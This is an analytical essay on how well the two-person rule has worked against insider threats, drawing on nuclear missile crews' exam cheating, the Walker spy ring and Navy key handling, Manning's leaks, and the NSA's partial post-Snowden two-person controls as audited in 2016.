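The officers still seem to have been competent. The pass mark was 90%, and the commander of the nuclear forces, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. They wanted perfect scores because their superiors used the scores to decide promotions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* supports his claim, since 95.6% of the 472 officers who retook the test passed, about the usual proportion, although around twenty failed.

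Cheating undermined the officers' independence. An officer who has accepted answers from a colleague can't easily report that colleague for something else, because the colleague can report him too. The practice was also widespread. Minot's missile wing had 150 launch officers in 2013, according to MPR News' *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (2013). If Malmstrom had between 150 and 200, then the 79 who had cheated or known about it were between 40% and 53% of its launch officers, and between 15% and 28% of randomly chosen pairs would have included only such officers. A two-person rule rests on the assumption that if one member of a pair goes wrong, the other will probably object, and when it came to cheating, that assumption was false for many pairs.

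Their superiors had encouraged this, at least indirectly. The investigators' report, quoted in the Observer-Reporter, found that leaders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" improper help for those who might fall short. The Air Force removed nine officers in leadership positions and the wing commander resigned, though none of them had taken part in the cheating.

Wilson said investigators found no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. They had talked to focus groups there, and he had asked every crew member to disclose anything that might disqualify them from nuclear duty. This is weak evidence that no one cheated, because cheaters would have had to incriminate themselves.

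### Inspections and firings

Inspections should give a more regular measure of how well units follow the rules, but inspectors missed the shortcuts at Minot before 2007. The Board noted that a readiness inspection sometimes required a bomber unit to prepare only one aircraft. More inspections might not help. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the Board recommended fewer inspections when it reviewed the Air Force's nuclear units again, three and a half years after the flight. Wilson said constant testing and inspection at Malmstrom had made people too afraid of failure to admit their weaknesses.

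Units can also prepare for an inspection in ways that make the result meaningless. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes mock attacks at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The security contractor told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses.

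Disciplinary actions are an even rougher guide. The Air Force took 17 of Minot's 150 launch officers off duty in 2013, and in 2024 it dismissed the commander responsible for missile maintenance at Malmstrom (*Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation*, 2024). Such actions may mean that a unit has become worse or that its superiors have become stricter. Estimating how often teams break the two-person rule would require counting all violations, including unreported ones, and all the times a team could have committed one.

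### How often is one of the two unfit?

The Personnel Reliability Program has better numbers, though they count people decertified rather than violations. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the Department of Defense's annual figures. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people and decertified 5,128, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and fell to 2.6% in 1986. In 1990 it was 2.9%, or 1,900 people out of 66,510. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (GAO, 1992), a review by Congress's auditors, put permanent decertifications at less than 4% a year.

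Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the decertifications between 1975 and 1990. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable, 16% for courts-martial and similar misconduct, 15% for poor attitude, 11% for alcohol and 8% for negligence. Abrams thinks the rate fell in the 1980s mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981.

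Abrams concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but 1,900 is the number removed in a year. The number serving at any one time is the annual removals multiplied by the average time, in years, that a person was unfit before the program removed them. If that average was three months, about 475 of the people removed would have been serving at once. Abrams's figure is right for this group only if the average was a full year.

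The table uses the 1990 rate and assumes that commanders pair people at random:

| Average time unfit before removal | Share unfit at any moment | Pairs with at least one unfit member | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 year | 2.9% | 5.7% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 2 years | 5.8% | 11.3% | 1 in 300 |

These estimates are rough. They leave out unfit people whom the program never caught, and they count some people, such as those with a poor attitude, who were probably no danger to a weapon. Still, they are the nuclear record's best quantitative argument for the rule. With a one-year delay, a person working alone would be unfit about 3% of the time, while both members of a pair would be unfit less than 0.1% of the time.

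The argument depends heavily on independence. If unfitness in one member of a pair is correlated with unfitness in the other, the chance that both are unfit is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share of people who are unfit and ρ is the correlation. Two people in the same unit may drink together or buy drugs from the same person, so ρ is unlikely to be zero. With p at 2.9%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 270.

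The delay before removal depends partly on whether colleagues report problems, and often they did not. A Defense Department official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. GAO describes two Navy cases, both involving men certified as reliable. In 1989 a serviceman killed himself on guard duty, and others who had heard him talk about suicide said they had thought he was joking. In the other case, a sailor's peers knew that he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem with killing. The officials who ran the program learned none of this, and he killed three people and then himself. Abrams identifies him as a technician on a missile submarine.

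In response, the Department drafted a requirement to report such behavior in colleagues. This evidently did not solve the problem, since the cheating at Malmstrom went on for about two years and came to light only through the drug case.

### Who steals nuclear material?

No one is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, but people have stolen the uranium and plutonium that bombs are made from. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every such theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, which suggests that insiders were involved in those too.

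Leonid Smirnov, one of the best-documented nuclear thieves, was a trusted longtime employee of the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, Russia. In 1992 he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A two-person rule would have forced him to take the uranium in front of a colleague, if the rule covered the place where he took it and the colleague could tell that some was missing.

The two-person rule would have done less against the group of insiders who, in 1998, tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material, potentially enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities. The Russian security service announced that it had foiled the attempt, but there is little independent information about it.

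Groups are less common than lone insiders, but not rare. Bunn and Sagan cite a database compiled by researchers at RAND in which conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. A two-person rule would not stop all of the other 90%, because many of those criminals presumably acted alone only because they could. If their employers had required two people, some would have given up, while others would have recruited somebody or found a way around the rule. When Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, and none thought that of several insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan think this is complacent, and recommend that sites plan for a small group.

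They also cite a study of tamper-indicating seals, one of the Air Force's substitutes for a second person. It covered 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. All of them could be beaten with materials from a hardware store, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection revealing it. The Air Force's approved seals may be better, and its checks on seal numbers make a simple replacement harder, but the study suggests that an unbroken seal is weak evidence that nobody has been inside.

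### Can more people make security worse?

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that requiring more people, an obvious answer to conspiracies, can backfire. He was writing about the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and he gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

One is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. With guards, the fault may be one of the guards. Suppose that each guard has a 10% chance of missing an intruder and a 0.1% chance of being a traitor who lets the intruder in. The chance that the site fails is then roughly

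0.1ⁿ + 0.001n,

where n is the number of guards. It falls from 10.1% with one guard to 1.2% with two and 0.4% with three, but then it starts to rise, because a fourth guard adds more risk of treason than he removes in missed intruders. The numbers are invented, but the threat is not. In the RAND database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. After death threats in 1984, officials assigned extra security personnel to the residence of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. Two of her own guards assassinated her that October, and one of them was a recent addition.

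Sagan's next reason is social shirking, where each person does less because others share the job. Before an Army psychiatrist killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, counterterrorism offices in San Diego and Washington both knew that he had been emailing a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. The missed checks at Minot fit this pattern, since each crew knew that other crews would check or had already checked.

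The last is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Bunn saw something similar at a Russian institute that had two radiation detectors in the hallway outside its vault, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday a neighboring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Any insider would have known that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday.

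The evidence for Sagan's argument as a whole is mixed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system, and its results support two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism could make security worse, but the size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions.

The best reply is Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn accepts the mechanisms and adds others. For example, he says new measures may weaken the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But he points out that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to hire, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. He notes that Sagan acknowledged this.

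Common-mode error, in Sagan's sense, is a much stronger objection to hiring a fourth guard than to requiring a second keyholder. A treacherous guard adds to the danger because he can open the door by himself, whereas a treacherous keyholder needs the other's help. Shirking and overcompensation are objections to both.

The rule can still increase the insider threat indirectly. To keep two people on every shift, an organization may have to authorize about twice as many people, all of whom learn its routines. If there is a way to bypass the rule, any one of them could use it alone.

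## How did the rule reach code keys and classified computers before 2013?

The US military also applies the two-person rule to cryptographic keys. A key sets how an encryption machine scrambles a message, and anyone with the key and the right kind of machine can unscramble it. In the 1960s the Navy distributed many of its keys as printed *key lists*. These gave a machine's settings for a period such as a month, so a single sheet could expose every message that used those settings.

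Losing a single key list, like losing a single nuclear weapon, can be catastrophic. But a thief can copy a key, unlike a warhead, and leave the original in the safe. The next inventory then shows nothing missing, and the owner goes on using the key. Laura Heath, an Army major, studied the Navy's fleet broadcasts in a 2005 master's thesis. In her abstract, reproduced by the blog Whitecaps (2005), she calls the Navy's auditing methods "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying".

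Keys also remain valuable after they expire. An enemy who records enciphered radio messages can read them months later if he gets the key. The Navy therefore has to protect a key list until someone destroys it.

### Two-person integrity

Under *two-person integrity* (TPI), nobody may ever have sole possession of keys or cryptographic maintenance manuals, and two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles them. The container that holds them has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The encryption equipment sits behind a physical barrier with two locking devices, because otherwise one person could get at a key already loaded into a machine.

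The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) bases its rules on those of the NSA, among others. It applies two-person integrity (TPI) to the managers who receive and issue keys and to the people who use them. It allows exceptions and requires people to report violations. The manual covers safe combinations in the same article as the PINs and passwords for the computers that manage electronic keys, because anyone who knows such a password may not need to open the safe. It does not cover the sealed authenticators for nuclear orders, which have their own two-person control rules.

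The nuclear rule sometimes lets a team member go out of sight. TPI requires closer watching because someone can photograph a key list in a few seconds.

The two combinations also make it harder to schedule shifts. A Navy veteran who signed himself Boyd recalled in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier, 2005) that after the change, commands divided everyone into two groups and that this became "a scheduling nightmare". If ten people share the duty and five know each combination, they can form 45 pairs, but only 25 can open the safe, because in the other 20 both people know the same combination.

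### John Walker

John Walker was a Navy communications specialist who sold keys and other secrets to the Soviet Union for almost 18 years. The fullest account cited here is USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), which the Naval Institute first published in 2010. Before he began spying, Walker ran the radio room of a missile submarine, received a top secret cryptographic clearance, and passed the Personnel Reliability Program's screening for nuclear duties.

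In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money. He photocopied the following month's key list for the KL-47, a rotor encryption machine, put the copy in his pocket, and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. The KGB compared the list's format with NSA papers from another spy, concluded that it was genuine, and gave Walker a few thousand dollars.

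A key is of limited use without the machine. In January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, a newer cipher machine used throughout the Navy. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 and its manuals on board, and it apparently passed the material to Moscow. The KGB also gave Walker an electronic device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors.

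Most of his copying was simple. As an armed forces courier, he could carry documents out of the headquarters to his room in the officers' quarters, where he photographed them with a miniature camera. Hundreds of messages crossed his desk in a single watch, but he had to be selective because at first everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside a soda can. He had less access after he moved to a training post in San Diego, so he carried documents out of a classified library, past checkpoints staffed by Marines. He also forged papers showing that his security clearance had been renewed.

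Walker later said that he had mostly supplied expired key lists, which the Navy guarded much less carefully, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many people believe him. But he made only about two deliveries a year, so if he copied key lists at a steady rate, the KGB would have received them an average of three months after he copied them. This fits the assessment in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) that many messages were probably months old when the Soviets read them. Smith, a Navy captain, thought the messages probably did the most damage by teaching the Soviet Navy about its own weaknesses and about future American weapons. A KGB defector said the ring had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages.

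Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and lived off other people's access. He had three recruits:

- Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and old friend, was spying by the summer of 1975. He supplied key lists and photographs of several encryption systems, and for a time held Walker's former job on the supply ship *Niagara Falls*. At a communications center in California he found it harder to photograph documents unseen, so Walker bought a van in which he could do it in a nearby parking lot.
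- Arthur Walker, John's older brother, worked for a defense contractor and provided ship repair records and damage-control manuals.
- Michael Walker, John's son, copied more than 1,500 documents from the administration office of the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* after his father recruited him in 1983.

John Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army, but she refused.

Navy security never caught any of them. Walker's former wife, Barbara, had known about the spying since the late 1960s and reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A supervisor found the report about a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker on May 20, 1985, after he had left 127 documents from the *Nimitz* at a drop site. Walker and Arthur received life sentences, Whitworth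 365 years and Michael 25 years.

TPI would have made the keys much harder to steal. Walker and Whitworth had each handled keys alone, and according to USNI News' dates, they were never posted together while both were spying, so neither could have acted as the other's second person. But the ring also sold a lot of other material. Walker photographed war plans, operational orders and intelligence digests, which TPI does not cover.

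### Before and after 1985

Smith argued that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. This is hard to reconcile with Heath's finding that the audits could not detect copying even in theory, since a unit could then have followed the procedures perfectly while Walker photographed its key lists. Smith also suggested that the NSA may have had an institutional bias against suspecting its own systems. Yet before the agency knew about Walker, it had learned that the KGB had a new department for recruiting foreign code clerks. An internal study then concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and that the agency should make every effort to protect them better.

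The best official account of the older rules is in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), by the DoD Security Review Commission, which the Secretary of Defense set up a month after Walker's arrest. Until 1975, the Department of Defense formally authorized each person with access to cryptographic material and made them sign a statement acknowledging their responsibilities. The department dropped this program because it covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to bring little benefit. The commission does not mention a second person in its description of the program. The program was in force for Walker's first eight years as a spy and did not stop him.

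One existing rule did require two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever someone destroyed Top Secret material. The commission found that many parts of the Department did not follow or enforce the rules on these certificates. Even if everyone had complied, a certificate would have shown only that the original was gone, since Walker could have copied it the day before.

The Navy's first response was to reduce the number of people with access to classified material and to start random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. In November 1985 the commission made 63 recommendations, three of which bear directly on lone copying:

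- The Department should start a new "crypto-access" program for people who handle large quantities of keys or very sensitive ones. They would have to agree to a polygraph examination if asked.
- It should control copying machines better, for example by letting only designated clerks use them, by locking them up, or by requiring two people to be present.
- Employees should not work alone where Top Secret material is in use or stored, although the head of each military department or agency could grant waivers.

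The last of these would have created something close to a no-lone zone in thousands of ordinary offices and protected the war plans as well as the keys. But the waivers left the decision to the organizations that would pay for the extra people. The recommendations were unanimous, and the commission's members included Fred Iklé, the former RAND analyst, and William Odom, the director of the NSA.

None of them is TPI as the Navy later practised it. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, dates two-person control of the Navy's keys to the aftermath of the Walker case, and Boyd remembered the same. Neither is an official source, and some commands may have required two people for certain keys earlier. The official record shows that the older access controls were weak, that the commission wanted two people in more places, and that TPI was in force for Navy keys by 2017.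 The Navy probably adopted TPI because of Walker's arrest.

### Classified computers after Manning

The commission also called for long-term work on copying machines with built-in controls against unauthorized use. By 2010, people often copied documents using a computer with a disc drive. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents from SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, and gave them to WikiLeaks. According to Marcy Wheeler in *The Nation*, she allegedly used a CD labeled "Lady Gaga".

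A disc of music would not have stood out in Manning's unit, because analysts there routinely loaded music, films and games onto the classified machines, as eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* describes. Her supervising officer testified that "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day". The Pentagon had begun installing controls on removable media in the United States in 2008, but found this harder in Iraq, where many of the systems were "cobbled together". An official told senators that the military had accepted the risk for the sake of "speed and agility", according to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*.

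After the disclosures, the Department of Defense ordered its organizations to disable writing to removable media on classified computers. A memorandum of November 28, 2010 called this a "temporary technical solution", eWeek reported, and the Air Force told its staff to stop all such transfers from SIPRNet immediately. The military required a second person when someone still had to move data off the classified networks, for instance to a system not connected to them.

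The two-person requirement therefore applied only to the exceptions. By March 2011 a majority of SIPRNet terminals could no longer write to removable media, according to testimony quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). On the "few machines" that still could, new software would report every write operation in real time. It is unclear how many machines were exempt or how often a second person took part. The emptywheel blog post *One Year After Collateral Murder Release, DOD's Networks Are Still Glaring Security Problem* estimated that the Pentagon would need at least another year before it could track who was looking at which data across its network.

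Disabling the drives probably did more than a second person could have. A second person can see which key list a colleague takes out of a safe. When the colleague writes a disc, though, the observer sees file names and a progress bar, and cannot check the contents of a quarter of a million cables. To judge the transfer, the observer would have to compare it with a specific, limited request.

The order also did little about system administrators. Somebody has to be able to re-enable a disabled drive, and on most networks that is an administrator.

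### The NSA's own administrators

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and helped set the rules for other organizations' code keys. But its director, Keith Alexander, did not announce a two-person rule for its own system administrators until June 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. He said the system "did not work as it should have", but that does not explain why the agency had not adopted the rule earlier. Dave Frymier, chief information security officer of the technology company Unisys, said in Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* that he was among those "who wonder why they hadn't been doing this all along".

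The most obvious explanation is that requiring a second administrator for sensitive work would have taken up a lot of staff time, since the NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators. Route Fifty adds that organizations want their systems running every day but tend to worry about security only after an incident.

Administrators' work is also harder to supervise. One reader of Schneier's post pointed out that a printed key is a physical object that people handle by a fixed procedure, so a partner can easily spot a deviation. Administrators often fix faults that have no set procedure, and a computer can copy data without anything visible happening in the room. Another reader noted that two administrators would spend hours together and might come to trust each other too much to watch properly.

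The NSA may also have believed that its screening already dealt with insiders. Before 1985 it was almost the only part of the Department that required polygraph examinations for continued access. Its spy scandal that year would not have suggested a two-person rule either, because Ronald Pelton, a former employee, had sold the Soviets what he remembered, and a second person at the copying machine would not have prevented that.

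The 1985 recommendations may not have applied to much of the NSA's work. The DoD Security Review Commission generally excluded sensitive compartmented information, the category that covers much signals intelligence, because the Director of Central Intelligence set the rules for it. Odom could therefore endorse a ban on working alone with Top Secret material without committing the NSA to the same ban for its most sensitive data.

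## What did the NSA adopt after Snowden, and did it carry it out?

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced two kinds of two-person rule. One required a second administrator to be present when someone accessed or moved sensitive data, and the other required two people to enter a server room together. Auditors found in 2016 that the agency had only partly carried out the server-room rule, and its own inspectors still listed the problem in 2022. None of the audits cited here tested the rule on accessing or moving data.

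### Snowden's access

Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, employed by the computer company Dell until early 2013 and then by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for less than three months. He told the South China Morning Post that he took the Booz Allen job because it gave him access to lists of computers the NSA had hacked.

NSA officials told NPR in September 2013 that many of the documents had been in a part of the internal network meant for sharing files. One of Snowden's duties was to move especially sensitive documents from there to somewhere more secure. If so, he didn't have to break in to read or copy them, and his activity would have looked like normal administrator work to anyone watching the network.

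Officials told The New York Times in early 2014 that Snowden had used cheap web-crawling software, which follows links and copies each page it reaches, so it could run while he did other work. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden instead says he built a system called Heartbeat that gathered documents from across the network for colleagues to read, and that he copied files onto tiny memory cards and carried them out past the guards. In both accounts, he used software to gather the documents and didn't need anyone else's approval to do so.

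Whether Snowden also used other people's accounts is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2013 that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords. Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. An NSA memo to Congress in February 2014 described one case, in which a civilian employee typed his password at Snowden's computer and Snowden captured it.

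The number of documents Snowden took is also in dispute. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) says in a 2016 audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, that a contractor in Hawaii removed about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The audit is the most detailed public account of the NSA's response, but it describes his methods only as "various techniques". Snowden has said that official figures this large are much too high because they include documents he only looked at. Alexander said in late 2013 that up to 200,000 documents had reached journalists, which is compatible with either account, since Snowden may not have handed over everything he took.

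### The keyboard and the room

Alexander told the House intelligence committee on June 18, 2013 that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for system administrators and on ways to stop people from taking information out of its systems. He gave more detail a month later at a security conference in Aspen, Colorado. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, also spoke there. Carter blamed the leak on two mistakes: the government had concentrated an enormous amount of information in one place, and it had let one person access and move it. He compared the remedy to the handling of nuclear weapons.

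A news report reproduced on Schneier's blog that July described both rules. Under the keyboard rule, an administrator like Snowden could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Under the room rule, the NSA locked the server rooms that held such data and let people enter only in pairs. The NSA calls the room rule *two-person access* (TPA). Alexander said the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies would adopt the safeguards after the NSA had tried them.

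The two rules cover different acts. The room rule puts a witness beside anyone in a server room, where a person can pull out a disk, plug in a storage device, or type at a console attached to the machine. It doesn't apply when an administrator works over the network from a desk in another building, and most of the job can be done that way. If the NSA enforced only the room rule, an administrator could avoid it by working over the network, which is mostly how accounts describe Snowden's copying.

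The keyboard rule is also harder to enforce. A door can have a lock that opens only for two badges, but an ordinary administrator's account opens with one person's credentials. Unless the software requires a second person, the rule relies on the first administrator to call a colleague over, and someone who plans to steal files will not do that. The 2013 reports do not say whether the NSA had changed its software, or whether the second administrator had to understand the task rather than just be present.

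Alexander said it would take time to extend the rule to all of the roughly 1,000 administrators and some 15,000 sites. That is a surprisingly large number of sites for one agency. The sites may be separate networks rather than buildings, or some may belong to other parts of the Defense Department.

In August 2013 Alexander told a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90%, though not fast enough, and that machines would take over work such as transferring data. Going from 1,000 administrators to 100 would remove 90% of the people who could steal files alone and reduce the number of possible conspiring pairs by 99%, from 499,500 to 4,950. But 100 administrators can form at most 50 pairs at one time, and fewer if they work in shifts, so the plan made the keyboard rule feasible only if automation removed most of the tasks that needed a pair.

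### Secure-the-Net and the audit of 2016

The NSA started a program called Secure-the-Net in June 2013. It grew to 40 initiatives in three categories: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and closer oversight of personnel. The director asked for all of them to be complete by June 2015. That month, the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

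Congress wanted an independent check. In the classified annex to an intelligence law for 2016, it required the Defense Department's inspector general to assess whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that the leak exploited and completed every initiative. The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They examined seven of the 40 initiatives, which they had chosen because they thought these posed a higher risk, and visited four sites:

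- NSA headquarters, outside Washington,
- NSA Texas,
- the Utah Data Center, and
- the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, where the NSA is a tenant.

The auditors did not choose the sites or the initiatives at random, so their results don't give a failure rate for the agency or for the program as a whole. None of the four sites was in Hawaii, so the audit doesn't show what had changed where Snowden worked. The government has since released the report with many passages and almost all the numbers blacked out, but the main findings are legible:

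| Initiative | Finding |
|---|---|
| 22: a new model for system administration | Effectively implemented |
| 34: assess the number of system administrators | Effectively implemented |
| 21: two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| 4: two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| 35: fewer people with privileged access | Not effectively implemented |
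| 33: fewer people authorized to transfer data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |
| 36: oversight of what privileged users do | Not effectively implemented |

DoD OIG auditors tested two-person access by reading the NSA's policies and each site's procedures, interviewing data center managers, reviewing logs, and trying to get into server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. They found that the sites followed consistent processes for authorizing people to enter, but that the racks were unlocked in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee the people and equipment inside the rooms.

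An unlocked rack undermines the rule even if two people always enter the data center together. The only protection is then the colleague's attention, and a data center can be so large that the two are several rows apart. If the racks are locked and someone else controls the keys, a technician replacing a part in one machine cannot easily reach the machine beside it.

It is unclear how much attention the NSA required of that colleague. The audit's glossary says that two-person access needs two authorized people, but the government redacted the rest of the definition. The missing words might require the two to stay within sight of each other, as in a no-lone zone, or to recognize an incorrect procedure, as on a nuclear team. Or they might require only that the two enter together.

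Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove his identity in at least two ways, so a captured password is not enough to use his account. Although its name resembles that of the two-person rule, it doesn't involve a second person. It would have helped with the incident in the NSA's memorandum, in which Snowden allegedly captured a colleague's password, but it would not restrict an administrator who logs in as himself. The NSA had begun with the administrators it considered highest-risk, but officials said they had followed no formal process to identify them, and the auditors found that the agency hadn't covered all of them.

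### Counting the people with access

An organization must know who its privileged users are to apply a two-person rule to them. Before Secure-the-Net, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. It gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a number in June 2013, shortly after the leak, but officials told the auditors that the number came from a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had.

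Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed some users' privileged access and required them to justify by email why they should get it back. Its deputy chief information officer said the removals were arbitrary. The NSA later made privileged users enroll again, but according to the DoD OIG, it did not require this of everyone, and the number of privileged users rose steadily once enrollment began. The NSA had recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013. The auditors repeatedly asked for documents showing the number of privileged users before and after the reduction, but officials could not provide them.

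The NSA made much the same mistake with its *data transfer agents*, the people it authorizes to move data on removable media, which Manning had used to take files. The old list of agents, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials estimated how many there had been. In January 2014 they told everyone who wanted the authority to request it. The NSA received fewer requests than the estimated number of former agents, treated the difference as a reduction, and recorded the initiative as complete in March.

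This comparison is meaningless if the estimate was wrong. Suppose officials guess that 1,000 people have access and 700 then apply to keep it. These numbers are invented because the government has blacked out the real ones. The agency has removed 300 people only if the guess was right, and if the true number was 700, it has removed nobody. The count of 700 is still useful as a starting point for reductions. At the NSA, however, the number of approved data transfer agents kept rising over the next twelve months. The deputy chief information officer said the real aim had been to overhaul how the agency vetted these people, not to reduce their number.

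This makes it hard to believe that Alexander's 90% cut went as planned, though the audit doesn't settle the question. System administrators are only one group of privileged users, and the published report doesn't include how many were left. The NSA could have cut their number while giving privileged access to other staff, or moved some into categories with fewer powers. Its new administration model, which the auditors considered effective, sorts privileged users into tiers according to the access their tasks require. This reduces what a person can do alone, but it doesn't require cutting the number of administrators by 90%.

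The NSA had also failed to fully implement technology for overseeing what privileged users did. Monitoring software can cover every administrator at once without lapses in attention, so it is the most plausible substitute for a second person. But a colleague can object before an act, while software usually raises an alarm afterward. If an administrator has already left with the files, the alarm helps only the investigation. If the agency had neither complete monitoring nor a second administrator present, a privileged user could still have acted alone with little chance of interruption.

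### The NSA's reply

The auditors blamed these failures mainly on the lack of a plan. The NSA had used working groups and informal discussions, which it did not document, to decide what each initiative required, and it had no consistent way to judge when an initiative was finished. Officials sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after reporting the initiative as complete. The agency did not finish assessing the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after it began the program.

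Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, defended the program in a written reply. He said there were "no silver bullets" in network security and the agency relied on layers of defense. He considered its progress "a good news story", given that the agency had not foreseen the leak and had to keep its intelligence work going throughout. He also said it had not been feasible to finish everything by June 2015.

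Smithberger objected particularly to a sentence in which the auditors cited the deputy chief information officer as saying that the NSA was more concerned with taking an action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. Smithberger asked them to describe the approach as tactical or reactionary, or as showing a sense of urgency. DoD OIG agreed that the NSA had acted tactically in a fluid situation, but kept the sentence because it thought the agency should still have had a strategy.

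Smithberger's argument about layers is reasonable, and the auditors accepted that no agency can eliminate the risk from insiders. But the argument depends on the layers being in place, and the audit found gaps in the locks on the racks, the authentication of administrators, the monitoring of their activity, and the control of removable media. An insider who got past one of these would have had a better chance of getting past the next. Urgency explains why the NSA acted before it had a plan in the summer of 2013, but it does little to explain why the agency told Congress two years later that 34 initiatives were complete when some were not.

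The agency agreed with all the recommendations, but its plans did not do everything the auditors wanted. Its strategy for expanding two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and its monitoring would not cover everyone with privileged access. The auditors asked the chief information officer to reconsider and send further comments by September 27, 2016.

### Did the keyboard rule ever take effect?

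The evidence that the NSA carried out the two-person rule is Alexander's own statement in July 2013 that the agency had implemented it and would need time to extend it. None of the inspectors general's reports cited here confirms this. The 2016 audit lists all 40 initiatives, but only the seven the auditors examined are legible. One of the other 33 could be a requirement for two administrators to work together.

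There are some reasons to doubt that the NSA carried out the two-person rule. The auditors picked the initiatives on privileged access that they thought mattered most, and a rule that no administrator could move sensitive data alone would have been an obvious choice. In the legible parts of their report, they discuss tiers of access, written justifications, authentication and monitoring, but never a second administrator. Smithberger doesn't mention a second administrator in the legible parts of his reply either, although a working two-person rule would have been his best answer to the finding that the NSA didn't fully monitor its privileged users.

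This evidence rests only on an omission, and much of the document is blacked out. The NSA may have applied the rule to a few especially sensitive systems, or required a second person only for transfers to removable media, as the military had done since 2010. But it seems unlikely that in 2016 the NSA was enforcing a general rule that administrators work in pairs.

Press reports have sometimes obscured the difference between the two rules. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes two-person access as a rule that nobody can reach sensitive information without another employee's approval. That is closer to multi-party authorization, and would cover a request made from any desk. But the audit finding it reports concerns only data centers and equipment rooms. A reader could easily conclude that the NSA had a general approval rule but was implementing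 it badly.

### The inspectors' findings, 2018 to 2022

That article was about the first unclassified semiannual report from the NSA's inspector general, Robert Storch, whose office published it in July 2018. The report covered October 2017 to March 2018 and said that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centers and equipment rooms. Nextgov noted that every item on that list was at least six months old, so the inspectors must have made the finding by the end of September 2017, at most about a year after the Defense Department's audit.

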